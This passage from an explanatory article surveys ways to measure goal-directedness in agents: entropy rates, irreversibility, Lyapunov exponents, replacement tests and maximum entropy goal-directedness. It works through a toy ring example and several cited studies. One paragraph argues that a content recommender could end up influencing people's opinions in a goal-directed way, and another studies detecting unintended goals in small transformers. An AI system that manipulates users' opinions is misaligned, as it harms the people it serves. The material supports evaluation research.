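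The *entropy rate* avoids both problems. It is the uncertainty about the next state given the present state, averaged over the states the agent visits. The circler has an entropy rate of 0, the slipping circler 0.47 bits and the random walker 1.58 bits, wherever they start. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2023) points out that a low entropy rate can accompany a high state entropy. In its example, an agent alternates between two states but very rarely stays in one of them for an extra step. If it stays in that state one time in a hundred, its entropy rate is 0.04 bits, but its state entropy is almost 1 bit, the maximum for two states.

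However, an agent can move predictably without going in a loop. An agent that walks once down a corridor of 1,000 squares, never visiting a square twice, has an entropy rate of 0 and a state entropy of almost 10 bits. Jarne Ornia and colleagues trained agents in a driving simulator to keep their entropy rate low. On a motorway, the agents slowed down and stopped overtaking. At a roundabout, where most of the unpredictability came from, they drove through at a constant high speed.

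### Return times and repeated sequences

Another test is to measure how much the time an agent takes to return to a state varies. The average return time doesn't help, because once the process has settled into a steady pattern, it depends only on the share of time spent in that state (it is 1 divided by that share). The circler and the random walker both take 8 steps on average to return to a square. But the circler takes exactly 8 every time, while the random walker's return times have a standard deviation of 14 steps, and a third of its returns take a single step. The slipping circler's return times have a standard deviation of 3.4 steps.

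Continuous states rarely repeat exactly, so physicists use recurrence plots, which have a dot at position (i, j) whenever the states at times i and j are within a chosen distance of each other. A diagonal line of dots means that two stretches of the path stay close to each other at every step. *Determination of chaotic behaviour in time series generated by charged particle motion* (2019), a study of particles near black holes, uses the share of dots that lie on diagonal lines. *Spinning charged test particle dynamics around a Schwarzschild black hole* (2026) relies mainly on the length of the longest diagonal, which is nearly as long as the whole record for a regular orbit and very short for a strongly chaotic one. An agent that stands still fills the plot with dots, so it gets a perfect score on both measures, as a cycling agent does. Unlike the cycling agent's plot, its plot has long vertical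 lines, which appear when an agent stays close to one earlier state.

Developers of language-model agents look for repeated actions instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that reports a loop when the agent makes the same tool call twice within a set number of steps. The ring has only three actions, so any four actions in a row include a repeat, and a window of three steps would flag every agent. The guide also suggests checking whether the state has stayed the same for several steps, but the two-square cycler would pass because its state changes at every step.

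*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) defines a loop more strictly, as a sequence of at least three actions that occurs at least twice in one trial. Success rates were lower where more trials contained loops, with a correlation of −0.69. There were fewer loops when the model's observations contained added errors, perhaps because a wrong observation can interrupt an agent's routine.

All these methods need a record of at least two full cycles. They also depend on how the state is described, since a state that includes a clock never repeats.

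### Net flow and irreversibility

A film of the circler looks different when played backwards, because the agent goes left instead of right. A film of the random walker looks much the same in both directions. To measure the difference, let p(x, y) be the share of all steps that go from state x to state y. The *net flow* from x to y is p(x, y) − p(y, x), and the irreversibility per step is

Σ p(x, y) log₂ (p(x, y) / p(y, x)), summed over all pairs of states

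This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the steps and the same steps in reverse. In *Entropy production and Kullback-Leibler divergence between stationary trajectories of discrete systems*, Roldán and Parrondo (2012) show that it captures all the irreversibility of a steady process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Physicists often call it entropy production, but *Broken detailed balance and entropy production in the human brain* (2020) warns against confusing this statistical quantity with physical entropy production.

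The slipping circler moves right nine times as often as it moves left, so its irreversibility is 0.9 × log₂ 9 − 0.1 × log₂ 9 = 2.54 bits per step. The table compares the agents after they have settled into their long-run behaviour.

| Agent | State entropy (bits) | Entropy rate (bits) | Return time to a visited square (steps) | Irreversibility (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walker | 3 | 1.58 | 8 on average, irregular | 0 |
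| Slipping circler | 3 | 0.47 | 8 on average, fairly regular | 2.54 |
| Circler | 3 | 0 | exactly 8 | infinite |
| Two-square cycler | 1 | 0 | exactly 2 | 0 |
| Goal-seeker | 0 | 0 | exactly 1 | 0 |

The circler's figure is infinite because the circler never moves left, so the formula divides by zero. Roldán and Parrondo describe two ways to avoid this. The first is to leave out any step whose reverse never occurs in the record. For the circler this removes every step, so the most one-directional agent on the ring would score 0. The second is to add a small number to every count. Adding 1 to the count for each pair of squares gives the circler 6.2 bits from a record of 800 steps and 9.9 bits from 8,000, so two agents' scores are comparable only if their records are equally long.

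This test can't detect the two-square cycler. Every move from square 0 to square 1 has a matching move back, so there is no net flow, and the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 looks the same in reverse. The same is true of a guard who walks to the end of a corridor and back. Pooling runs can also hide a flow. The variety-seeking mouse that lured a cat round an obstacle went clockwise about as often as anticlockwise, so its flows would nearly cancel over many runs.

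Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for cycling in language models in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*. They gave models a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1, B = 2 and so on) and asked for another. Treating each word as a state, they took 20,000 samples from each of three models. GPT-5 Nano produced 645 valid words. For 140 groups of three words, the researchers compared the probabilities of going round the group in each direction and found no difference beyond sampling error. They argue that this balance helps language models avoid repetitive cycles.

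But Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up alternating between "ATTITUDE" and "DISCIPLINE", a perfectly balanced cycle. The comparison also requires observed moves in both directions between each pair of words, so it would have left out a strictly one-way loop. The results are therefore weak evidence that language-model agents avoid cycles.

The length of each visit to a state can reveal a flow that the evaluator can't see directly. Suppose an evaluator records only whether the circler is on squares 0–3 or 4–7. There is no net flow between the two halves, but the agent spends exactly four steps in each half on every visit. A process with no net flow between its squares couldn't do this. If it can enter a half through some square, it can also leave from that square on the next step, so some visits would last only one step.

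In *Estimating entropy production from waiting time distributions*, Skinner and Dunkel (2021) turned this idea into a lower bound on the hidden irreversibility and applied it to sensor data on when cows lay down and stood up. The cows' periods of lying down were so regular that the underlying process must have had at least 3.5 to 5.9 bits of irreversibility per hour, depending on the herd. The method can't help with the two-square cycler because it has no hidden states.

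### Displacing the agent

None of these tests shows whether the agent would return to its loop after a disturbance. An evaluator can check by moving the agent and watching where it goes. The two-square cycler returns to squares 0 and 1 from anywhere on the ring. Mathematicians call a loop that attracts nearby paths a *limit cycle*. The circler instead continues from wherever it lands, so pushing it one square forward leaves it permanently one square ahead of where it would have been.

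In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found loops of this kind in agents with an internal memory. The agents learned to navigate mazes or play simple video games, and attempted the same level many times in a row. The researchers reset the environment after each attempt, but not the agent's memory. Once an agent had worked out the level, its memory traced nearly the same closed path on every attempt. When the researchers disturbed the memory or the agent's surroundings, the memory soon returned to that path.

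The resets help produce these loops by repeatedly giving the agent the same sequence of observations. Li and colleagues argue that the resets are not the whole explanation. They started networks from 100,000 random memory states, fed them repeated observations, and kept only the loops in which the network's actions would lead to those same observations. They found such loops in trained networks but not in random ones.

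Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, start an agent from many random positions and map where it ends up. They then restart the agent from each place other than the goal where runs collect, to see whether it can still reach the goal. In a maze with a U-shaped wall, the agent often ended up at such places but nearly always reached the goal after a restart, so these were only temporary stops. A pretrained agent for landing a spacecraft had a serious fault, because its runs collected in looping patterns away from the landing pad and no restarted run escaped. The combined density of these patterns was 3.9 times the peak density at the pad.

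This method requires knowing the goal. It can also miss a long loop, because agents spread evenly around the loop don't collect anywhere. More generally, a return after a push doesn't show that the agent caused it. The goal-seeker returns to square 0, but so does anything on the tilted ring, and friction or a drain can have the same effect.

### Lyapunov exponents

*Lyapunov exponents* put numbers on the displacement test for continuous states. The evaluator starts two copies of a system almost at the same point and measures how fast they separate:

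λ₁ = (1/t) ln (distance after t steps / starting distance)

for a very small starting distance and a long time t. If λ₁, the largest exponent, is negative, the copies converge. If it is positive, they separate exponentially until they are as far apart as the system allows. A system has as many exponents as it has state variables, one for each direction in which a small cloud of starting states can stretch or shrink. Their sum is the rate at which the volume of the cloud grows or shrinks.

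The largest exponent can be positive while the sum is negative. Suppose each step doubles the length of a small, flat cloud of states and cuts its width to a quarter. The exponents are ln 2 and −ln 4. The area halves at every step, so the differential entropy falls by 1 bit, but nearby states keep moving apart. If the agent stays within a bounded region, the cloud has to fold back on itself, forming a *chaotic attractor*. An evaluator who counts visits to bins of a fixed size would see the cloud spread over more and more bins, even as its area shrinks towards zero.

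In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) estimated the exponents of trained agents on seven simulated control tasks. For each task, they trained three agents with each of three methods, SAC (Soft Actor–Critic), TD3 and Dreamer V3. For comparison, they included an agent that took no actions. They followed each system for 1,000 steps from 20 starting states, with an initial displacement of 0.0001.

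With no actions, the largest exponent was 0, so small displacements neither grew nor shrank. This is partly because the state description includes horizontal position. A walking robot that starts a millimetre further along a flat floor and does nothing stays a millimetre ahead.

The trained agents changed the dynamics. On the three simplest tasks, moving a point mass to a target or balancing a pole on a cart, the agents trained with SAC and TD3 had negative exponents, so displaced copies came back together. Dreamer V3 gave slightly positive exponents on the same tasks. On the four tasks with a two-legged walker or a running cheetah, all three methods gave a positive largest exponent and a negative sum of exponents. The agents scored far better than an agent that did nothing, yet nearby trajectories diverged while staying inside a bounded region.

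Young and Pugeault then trained Dreamer V3 again with a penalty for futures that spread apart. The table gives the average scores out of 1,000 and the largest exponents.

| Task | Score | Largest exponent | Score with penalty | Largest exponent with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 870 | 0.033 | 881 | −0.028 |
| Balancing a pole | 979 | 0.025 | 971 | 0.023 |
| Swinging up a pole | 781 | 0.015 | 866 | 0.024 |
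| Walker standing | 973 | 0.169 | 962 | 0.065 |
| Walker walking | 949 | 0.161 | 951 | 0.141 |
| Walker running | 646 | 0.135 | 698 | 0.111 |
| Cheetah running | 738 | 0.034 | 675 | 0.028 |

An exponent of 0.161 would grow a displacement of 0.0001 to 1 in about 57 steps. The standing walker has the largest exponent and nearly the highest score. With the penalty, its exponent fell by more than half, but its score fell by only about 1%. A positive exponent therefore doesn't indicate that an agent lacks a goal, although it can indicate fragility. In the walker and cheetah tasks, the rewards also diverged, and a single tiny displacement could greatly change an agent's total reward.

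Later results differ between settings. Li and colleagues measured negative exponents in their trained agents and positive ones in random networks, the reverse of what one might expect from the walkers. Their tasks repeatedly returned the agent to the same start, which helps nearby paths converge. They call convergence the defining signature of a limit cycle, but an agent that has come to rest also has a negative exponent. Their evidence for loops therefore comes from the closed paths, not the exponents. The exponent can also depend on the stage of training. *Dynamic Reinforcement Learning for Actors* (2025) tracked a related exponent for an agent and its environment together. Under the paper's proposed training method, this exponent rose and then gradually fell.

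### Repetition with a purpose

An agent sometimes has to repeat a cycle to reach its goal. For example, a pendulum can balance upside down if its pivot moves up and down fast enough (the Kapitza pendulum). Andrejev (2026), in *Lyapunov Exponent as Physics-Informed Dense Reward*, trained an agent to do this using a reward based on the largest Lyapunov exponent, after an earlier agent had failed to find the movement. The new agent discovered the oscillation and also stopped the pendulum from swinging, so the pendulum's angle stays at one value while the pivot cycles. An evaluator who recorded only the pivot would see the cycle but not that it keeps the pendulum balanced.

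A running gait also repeats by design. In *Explicitly Encouraging Low Fractional Dimensional Trajectories Via Reinforcement Learning*, Gillen and Byl (2020) trained simulated robots to run and walk, then gave them extra training that favoured tightly repeating movements. The state included the robot's posture and velocities but not the distance it had travelled, which would have prevented any state from repeating. Before the extra training, each of the simulated cheetah's 10,000 recorded states fell in a separate small box. Afterwards, five boxes held all 10,000, because the gait repeated almost exactly every five steps. If the agent visits the five boxes equally often, its entropy falls from 13.3 bits to 2.3.

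The cheetahs kept about 90% of their average reward, so they were still running. But three of the ten walkers that had the same extra training forgot how to walk and stood still, and they also visited a very narrow range of states. Forward speed distinguishes the two outcomes, since it stays high only when the robot is running.

For a patrol, the relevant variable is coverage. The circler's position is as spread out as possible, but its coverage is completely regular, since after one lap it has always visited every square within the last 7 steps. A random walker takes 42 steps on average to visit them all, and the two-square cycler never leaves its two squares once it reaches them.

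An evaluator should choose such variables before looking at the data, because every loop keeps something constant. The two-square cycler, for instance, is never more than one step from square 0. A disturbance then gives a better test of whether the agent maintains the variable. If a wall blocks the way right from square 3, the circler pushes against it forever and its coverage collapses. A guard who wanted to check every square would turn round and go the other way. (How well a goal explains the circler's individual choices is a separate measurement.)

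Most language-model agents are also designed to run in a loop of planning, calling a tool and reading the result. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) is about failures in which nothing ends that loop. Common software frameworks set a maximum number of turns, which limits how long a stuck agent can run but doesn't distinguish it from one doing a long job. To tell the two apart, an evaluator could track something the task is meant to change, such as the number of tests a program passes. An agent that keeps editing and testing code may repeat those two actions for hours while that number rises. The household agent that went back and forth between the fridge and the microwave also repeated its actions, but it made no progress on its task.

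## Telling goal pursuit from passive settling

A marble in a bowl, like Flint's ball in a valley, always returns to the bottom. The states it visits narrow as reliably as those of the goal-seeker on the ring, but the marble has no goal. This is passive settling, in which the environment's dynamics cause the narrowing whatever the agent does. The tilted ring is another example. To tell passive settling from goal pursuit, an evaluator has to change something other than the agent's position and see whether the narrowing remains.

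### Heat and order

The marble stops because friction turns its energy into heat, which spreads into the bowl and the air. Something similar happens whenever a physical system narrows its states, because the second law of thermodynamics requires the lost entropy to go somewhere else. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, give the minimum cost for a system whose surroundings are at temperature T. To lose n bits of entropy, it must release heat of at least

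n k T ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A 10-gram marble that drops 10 centimetres and comes to rest releases about 0.01 joules, roughly a billion billion times the minimum for 3 bits.

Dissipation, the loss of useful energy as heat, accompanies goal pursuit but doesn't prove it. A robot that drives to its charger, for example, heats its surroundings. The amount of heat doesn't show how far a real system has narrowed its states either, because real systems release much more than the minimum that narrowing requires. A simulated agent's heat comes from the computer, which gets about as warm running a random walker as running a goal-seeker.

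Some systems without goals maintain a complex order for as long as energy flows through them. For example, a thin layer of liquid heated from below can form a regular pattern of rising and sinking currents, called Bénard cells. Kolchinsky and Wolpert class these cells as passive because they appear whenever the conditions are right, and contrast them with a bacterium that senses where food is and swims towards it.

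Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, argue that matter under a repeated outside force tends to form such order. England (2015), in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly*, proposes this as a general mechanism of self-organisation. The argument starts from a result by the physicist Gavin Crooks. If a system releases heat Q along some path, then

probability of the path / probability of its reverse = e^(Q/kT)

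A path that releases ten times kT ln 2 of heat is 1,024 times as likely as its reverse. Matter that absorbs energy from an outside force and releases it as heat therefore rarely returns to its earlier arrangement. Over time it may collect in arrangements that look well suited to the force, without any goal or natural selection.

This last step is controversial. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) points out that Crooks's result compares a path with its own reverse, not with other paths from the same start. In one simulation of chemical reactions, the system absorbed a lot of energy along the way, but its final states absorbed less than earlier ones. In Perunov and colleagues' own formula, releasing more heat makes an outcome more likely only when other things are equal, including the chance of returning to the start. But evaluators don't need to settle this dispute, because Bénard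 cells show that a system can stay within a narrow range of states and release heat without having a goal.

How long the narrowing lasts is not a reliable sign of goal pursuit either. A marble can lie at the bottom of a bowl for years, while an animal keeps its body temperature steady only as long as it eats. *Defining optimization* notes that many physical systems eventually spread out over their possible states, so their optimisation may be only temporary.

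### Where the system ends

Whether entropy falls depends on what the observer counts as the system. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, illustrates this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that controls a door between two chambers of gas. The demon lets molecules pass from right to left but not back, so all the gas ends up on the left. If each molecule was equally likely to start on either side, the gas loses 1 bit of entropy per molecule. But the demon's memory now records where each molecule started. The entropy of the gas and the demon together stays the same, just as the goal-seeker's entropy did when the state included its starting square.

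An observer who sees only the gas could say that it wants to shrink into the left chamber. Samengo accepts this description and concludes that goal-directed behaviour and falling entropy always go together. On this view, observers create agents by choosing where to draw an agent's borders. Perunov and colleagues similarly call it somewhat arbitrary to treat a whale as separate from the matter around it.

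If every fall in entropy counted as goal pursuit, the marble would have a goal too. Samengo partly avoids this by adding that observers ascribe purpose only when they see no source of order, or when the source would take too much effort to describe. For the marble, the slope of the bowl is an obvious source of order. If the demon acted only on weekdays, a model that gives the gas the goal of shrinking would fail every weekend, and observers would do better to include the demon.

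The border between the agent and its environment matters because the tests below replace or alter only the agent. Suppose a motor causes the narrowing in the tilted ring. If the motor is under the ring, the narrowing remains when the evaluator replaces the agent, but if it is in the agent's wheels and the evaluator replaces those too, the narrowing disappears. For a simple simulated agent, the obvious border is between the policy and the simulator. For a language-model agent, the evaluator has to decide whether its instructions, tools and stored notes belong to the agent.

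### Replacing the agent

As noted earlier, displacing the agent doesn't distinguish the goal-seeker from an agent on the tilted ring, and a larger disturbance may not either. If a wall separates squares 7 and 0, both agents get stuck on square 7 when they start on square 5. The goal-seeker gets stuck because it has a fixed action for each square, whereas a planning agent would turn round and go the long way.

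Replacing the agent with a random one does separate the two cases. On the plain ring, this raises the entropy at a late moment from 0 to 3 bits, which removes all the narrowing. On the tilted ring, the entropy stays at 0. The test can also measure how much of the narrowing comes from the agent and how much from the ring. Suppose a different ring carried every agent into squares 0 to 3 and kept it there, but let it move freely among them. A random walker would have 2 bits of entropy and a goal-seeker 0, so the ring would account for 1 bit of narrowing and the goal-seeker for 2.

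The bottle cap is a counterexample to this test. In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Filan credits the idea to Abram Demski. Water stays in a capped bottle but evaporates or spills without the cap. Suppose an evaluator divides a kitchen into 1,024 equal regions and the bottle fills one of them. If the water spreads evenly through the kitchen, removing the cap raises the entropy of a water molecule's position from 0 bits to 10. The cap scores higher than the goal-seeker, even though it is just a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in.

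Filan notes that Yudkowsky's approach would exclude the cap, because calling it a rigid object is simpler than calling it an optimiser. A second counterexample, Filan's liver, is harder to exclude because it is complicated, and without it he would die and stop earning money. But it would be wrong to say that the liver is optimising his bank balance.

One reader suggested counting both as products of an optimiser, since people designed the cap and evolution produced the liver. Filan replied that this rule would also link natural selection to maximising the number of Holiday Inns. Filan wanted a definition based on how a system works internally, so that developers could check a trained network for optimisation before running it. In a later review, Filan knew of no such definition.

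The replacement test can also miss a real optimiser. In Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, a good Go player is trying to win, unaware that the champion Shin Jinseo is standing behind them. If the player vanished or began to play badly, Shin would take over and do even better, so removing the player makes a win more likely. Similarly, a goal-seeker on the tilted ring would go to square 0 without the tilt, but the test doesn't count it as an optimiser because the tilt would take it there anyway.

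A reader replied that the player's real goal might be to win unaided, since someone who cared only about their side winning would let Shin play. But the player doesn't know that Shin is there. The same reader imagined a woman who loves paintings and regularly presses a button that destroys them, because everyone has convinced her that it creates them. If we inferred her goal from the results, we would wrongly conclude that she wants to destroy paintings.

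### Fixing the agent's responses

A bottle cap keeps water in without responding to anything. This suggests a different test, in which the agent still acts, but its actions are suited to another history. Bostock, in *Independent AI Research*, a series of online posts begun in 2021, measures optimisation in this way, as the difference between two entropies:

H(future when responses come from another history) − H(future when the agent responds normally)

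On the ring, an evaluator could record the goal-seeker's actions from square 5 (right, right, right, then stay) and replay them from every square. Each run would end three squares to the right of its start, so the final entropy would be 3 bits. The goal-seeker's final entropy is normally 0 bits, so its responses to its position account for 3 bits of narrowing. On the tilted ring, the replay would not change the final entropy.

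This test misses constant habits. Suppose an agent learns to reach the right-hand end of a corridor of eight squares by always going right. A recording from another run contains the same actions, so the difference is 0. The table shows how much the entropy rises from a uniform start in each test. Applying the first test to the cap means removing it.

| Case | Rise with random actions (bits) | Rise with another run's actions (bits) |
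|---|---|---|
| Goal-seeker | 3 | 3 |
| Two-square cycler | 2 | 2 |
| Circler | 0 | 0 |
| Any agent on the tilted ring | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor agent that always goes right | 3 | 0 |
| Bottle cap | 10 | 0 |

The test also needs some variation between runs. If every run began on square 5 and nothing happened by chance, the recorded actions would always be the right ones, and the goal-seeker would score 0 too.

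Kolchinsky and Wolpert's closely related scrambling test breaks the match between a system and its surroundings and measures how much the system's own entropy rises. For example, moving rocks to different fields makes little difference to how many crumble within a year. A hurricane maintains itself using only energy, so it will be much the same an hour after a move to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air. But birds that have hidden food also use information to maintain themselves. They are more likely to die in an unfamiliar forest, because their memories no longer match the hiding places.

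Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the term *semantic information* for information a system needs to maintain itself. If an animal has 1,001 bits of information about its surroundings, but only 1 bit, which of two places has food, affects its survival, then it has 1 bit of semantic information. Information can also have negative value, as it does for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. The results depend on the timescale, where the system's border is drawn and which new surroundings are chosen. A hurricane moved to a desert would not last long, but this would not show that it had been using information.

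Fixing responses solves the problem of the cap but not that of the liver. A liver responds to what is in the blood, and if it instead repeated responses suited to someone else's blood, its owner could fall ill and lose income. The test can therefore show that a system's responses affect a variable, but not that the system has a goal for that variable.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

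Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. It chooses left or right and slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. Left becomes the better choice if the experimenter changes the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1, or if the ice instead changes so that the mouse slips three quarters of the time. A mouse that wants cheese should switch in either case, once it has had enough trials to learn about the change.

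The full procedure changes one part of the system at a time while holding the others fixed, and checks whether the policy changes. It then cuts links between parts of the system to separate goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got cheese, changes to the ice would stop affecting its choice. The mouse therefore cares about its position only as a way of getting cheese. The same method would show that the liver does not pursue income, because it would go on working in the same way if its owner retired on a fixed pension.

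Kenton and colleagues apply their test to a proposal for making content recommenders safer by training them on the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of on real clicks. This is meant to remove any incentive to change people's opinions. But developers often build such models from records of how users reacted to earlier recommendations. If people's opinions shifted differently in response to content, the model would change, and so would the recommender's policy. By this test, the recommender would be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

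Most trained agents fail the test once training ends, as a thermostat does. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. A designer who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat as an agent only when it is taken together with the process that created it. They treat reinforcement learning the same way, because the training process adapts but the finished policy generally doesn't.

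Swapping left and right on the ring illustrates the difference. The goal-seeker still follows the policy it learned before the swap, so from square 5 it moves to 4, then to 3, then alternates between the two forever. From a uniform start, it still narrows its states by 1.6 bits, but it now ends up on the far side of the ring from square 0 unless it starts on square 0. With further training under the new controls, it would learn to reach square 0 again. On the tilted ring, the swap makes no difference, with or without further training.

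A similar test is to move the reward from square 0 to square 3 and continue training. A goal-seeker's destination should move too, while the tilted ring would still carry every agent to square 0. Retraining also distinguishes the corridor agent from a bottle cap. The corridor agent would learn to go left if the reward moved to the other end, but the cap would change only if the evaluator counted its manufacturer as part of the system. An agent that can learn within a run, or that understands written instructions, may adapt without retraining.

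An agent's failure to adapt is weaker evidence against goal pursuit than adaptation is for it. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure is correct for agents that find the best policy after each change, but real training often fails to find it. The procedure also assumes that the experimenter can change each part of the system at will, which is easier in a simulator than in a deployed product.

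The result also depends on how the evaluator describes the system. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the cheese out of the description makes the mouse's position look like its goal. MacDermott and colleagues object that the procedure finds an agent in the mouse example only if the description includes separate variables for how each part works, although the system is essentially the same either way. They also object that the procedure gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas goal-directedness seems to be a matter of degree.

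### An experiment on small transformers

In *Measuring Learned Optimization in Small Transformer Models* (2024), Bostock used the fixed-response measure to look for unintended targets in transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The transformers learned to continue a sequence that alternated between numbers from 0 to 7 and numbers from 8 to 15. Each number from 0 to 7 followed from the previous 16 numbers by a fixed rule 98% of the time and was random otherwise.

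After this first stage, Bostock trained the models by reinforcement learning. The model chose a number from 8 to 15, and the sequence rule produced the next number. The model succeeded if that number was 0, 2, 4 or 6. Bostock trained five models at each of four sizes, from 18,000 to 402,000 parameters, and then repeated the reinforcement learning with two other sets of successful numbers, one of two numbers (0 and 4) and one of six (all but 3 and 7). All the groups did much better than chance, and larger models succeeded more often.

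To measure optimisation, Bostock let a model respond to each of 200 sequences and calculated the entropy of the numbers that came next. For comparison, Bostock then inserted the model's choice for a different sequence into all 200. The model's score was the average increase in entropy over many such choices.

A success rate implies a minimum score. Suppose that all outcomes are equally likely when the responses are fixed, that a share p of them count as successes, and that the model succeeds with probability s. Its score is then at least

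s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p))

in nats, a unit equal to 1.44 bits. The minimum applies when the model spreads its successes evenly over all the successful outcomes and its failures evenly over the rest. Any unevenness lowers the entropy and raises the score.

Suppose six of the eight outcomes are successes and a model succeeds 85% of the time, compared with 75% by chance. The formula gives a minimum score of 0.85 × ln(0.85/0.75) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.25) ≈ 0.03 nats. But a model could achieve the same success rate by producing a 2 in 85% of cases and a 3 in the other 15%. The entropy of its outcomes would then be 0.42 nats, compared with 2.08 nats for eight equally likely outcomes, so it would score 1.66 nats, over 50 times the minimum. This would show that the model was steering towards a much smaller set of outcomes than its task required.

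Most of the trained models scored close to the minimum for their own task. Bostock then simulated unintended targets by testing models on tasks they had not trained for. Models trained to produce 0 or 4 usually did well on the task that also accepted 2 and 6, and some did better than models of similar size that had trained on it. Their different target therefore could not be detected from their success rates, but their optimisation scores were higher than their success implied. For example, a model that always produced 0 or 4, equally often, would have a perfect success rate on the wider task. Perfect success on that task requires 0.69 nats of optimisation, but the model would score 1.39.

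A high score doesn't always mean something has gone wrong. If six outcomes are equally acceptable, a model that always produces the same one does its task perfectly but narrows its states more than necessary. It may have learned an unintended goal or just settled on the first method that worked. If it does have an unintended goal, the score doesn't identify it. In the experiment, Bostock already knew what each model had been trained for.

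Some models scored below the supposed minimum. Bostock attributes this partly to measurement error and partly to the assumption of equally likely outcomes, which was probably false. The success rate remained quite high even when the responses came from other sequences, and it barely depended on model size. This may be because the models had learned to favour numbers that often led to success whatever came before. Such habits do not raise the score on the fixed-response measure, and neither does the corridor agent's behaviour.

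The sequence rule also scored above zero, although it has no goal. Each number depends on earlier ones, so inserting a number from another sequence disrupts what follows. An evaluator should therefore compare a model's score with the score the environment gets without the model, not with zero.

The experiment is a very small proof of concept. The models looked one step ahead in a world with eight outcomes, each counted as either a success or a failure. Bostock notes that the formula doesn't cover agents that try to maximise a numerical score. For an agent that browses the web or writes software, an evaluator would also have to decide which outcomes to distinguish and estimate how likely each would be without the agent's responses.

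## Testing whether a goal explains the behaviour

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which MacDermott and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures how well a particular goal accounts for what an agent does. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. Replacing an agent shows only whether it caused the narrowing, and retraining it shows only whether its policy adapts.

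A goal alone doesn't predict behaviour, because agents can be good or bad at pursuing it. So for each possible level of success, MEG takes the most random policy that reaches that level on average. This adds no assumptions about the agent beyond its goal and its success. MEG then picks the policy that best predicts the agent's actions, and the score is how much better that policy predicts them than a uniform guess does.

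### Formula and algorithm

For a goal expressed as a utility function, the score of an agent with policy π is

MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − log (1/|A|) ) ]

E is the average over the agent's own runs, the sum is over its decisions, and |A| is the number of available actions. The number β sets the level of success. The policy π_β is uniformly random at β = 0 and approaches the best possible policy as β grows.

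In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and then moves left or right. Cheese has a utility of 1 and no cheese has a utility of −1. With a single decision, π_β picks each action with probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, π_β predicts its choices best at β = ln 2, where π_β also picks the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for a uniform guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

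With several decisions, an action's value also depends on what follows it. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, using

Q(s, a) = U(s) + E[ (1/β) log Σ e^(βQ(s′, a′)) ]

where the sum is over the next actions a′ and the average is over the next state s′. The policy π_β picks each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ). To find the best β, the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Compute π_β for the current β.
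2. Compare the average utility that the agent earns with the average that π_β earns.
3. Raise β if the agent earns more, and lower it if the agent earns less.

The prediction's accuracy has a single peak in β, so this search can't get stuck at a lower local maximum. If the agent plays perfectly, β grows without limit, but the score still converges.

When the goal is unknown, a neural network can assign a utility to each state, and the algorithm adjusts the network and β together. This search can get stuck at a local maximum, so the result is a lower bound on the true score.

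### Properties of the score

Doubling every utility halves the best β and leaves the policy unchanged, so MEG doesn't have the scaling problem of Wentworth's description lengths. Fixing β at 1 would bring the problem back. Doubling the utilities would then raise the perfect mouse's average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018, so the mouse would seem to want the cheese more even though its behaviour hadn't changed.

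Behaviour scores 0 if it is random or if the actions can't affect the utility. The maximum score is log |A| per decision, so longer runs allow higher totals, and scores per step are easier to compare. An agent that performs as badly as possible scores as high as one that performs as well as possible, because neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative for agents that do worse than random if an evaluator wants to distinguish the two.

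They also prove that if an agent's actions can affect next week's state only through tomorrow's, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. An evaluator with a complete enough description of tomorrow's state therefore doesn't have to run the environment for a week to find signs of a goal.

For a known goal, the only property of the agent that affects its score is the average utility it earns. Summing the logarithms of π_β over a run cancels the value of every state after the first, leaving β times the agent's utility and a term that is the same for every agent. MEG is therefore the least that any policy could diverge from random behaviour while earning that average utility. This is close to Garrabrant's measure with its two distributions swapped, but applied to actions instead of outcomes.

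### Scores on the ring

Suppose the goal can be any utility function over the eight squares, and the agent starts on a square chosen uniformly at random. The random walker scores 0 because it picks its actions at random, and every agent on the tilted ring scores 0 because its actions have no effect.

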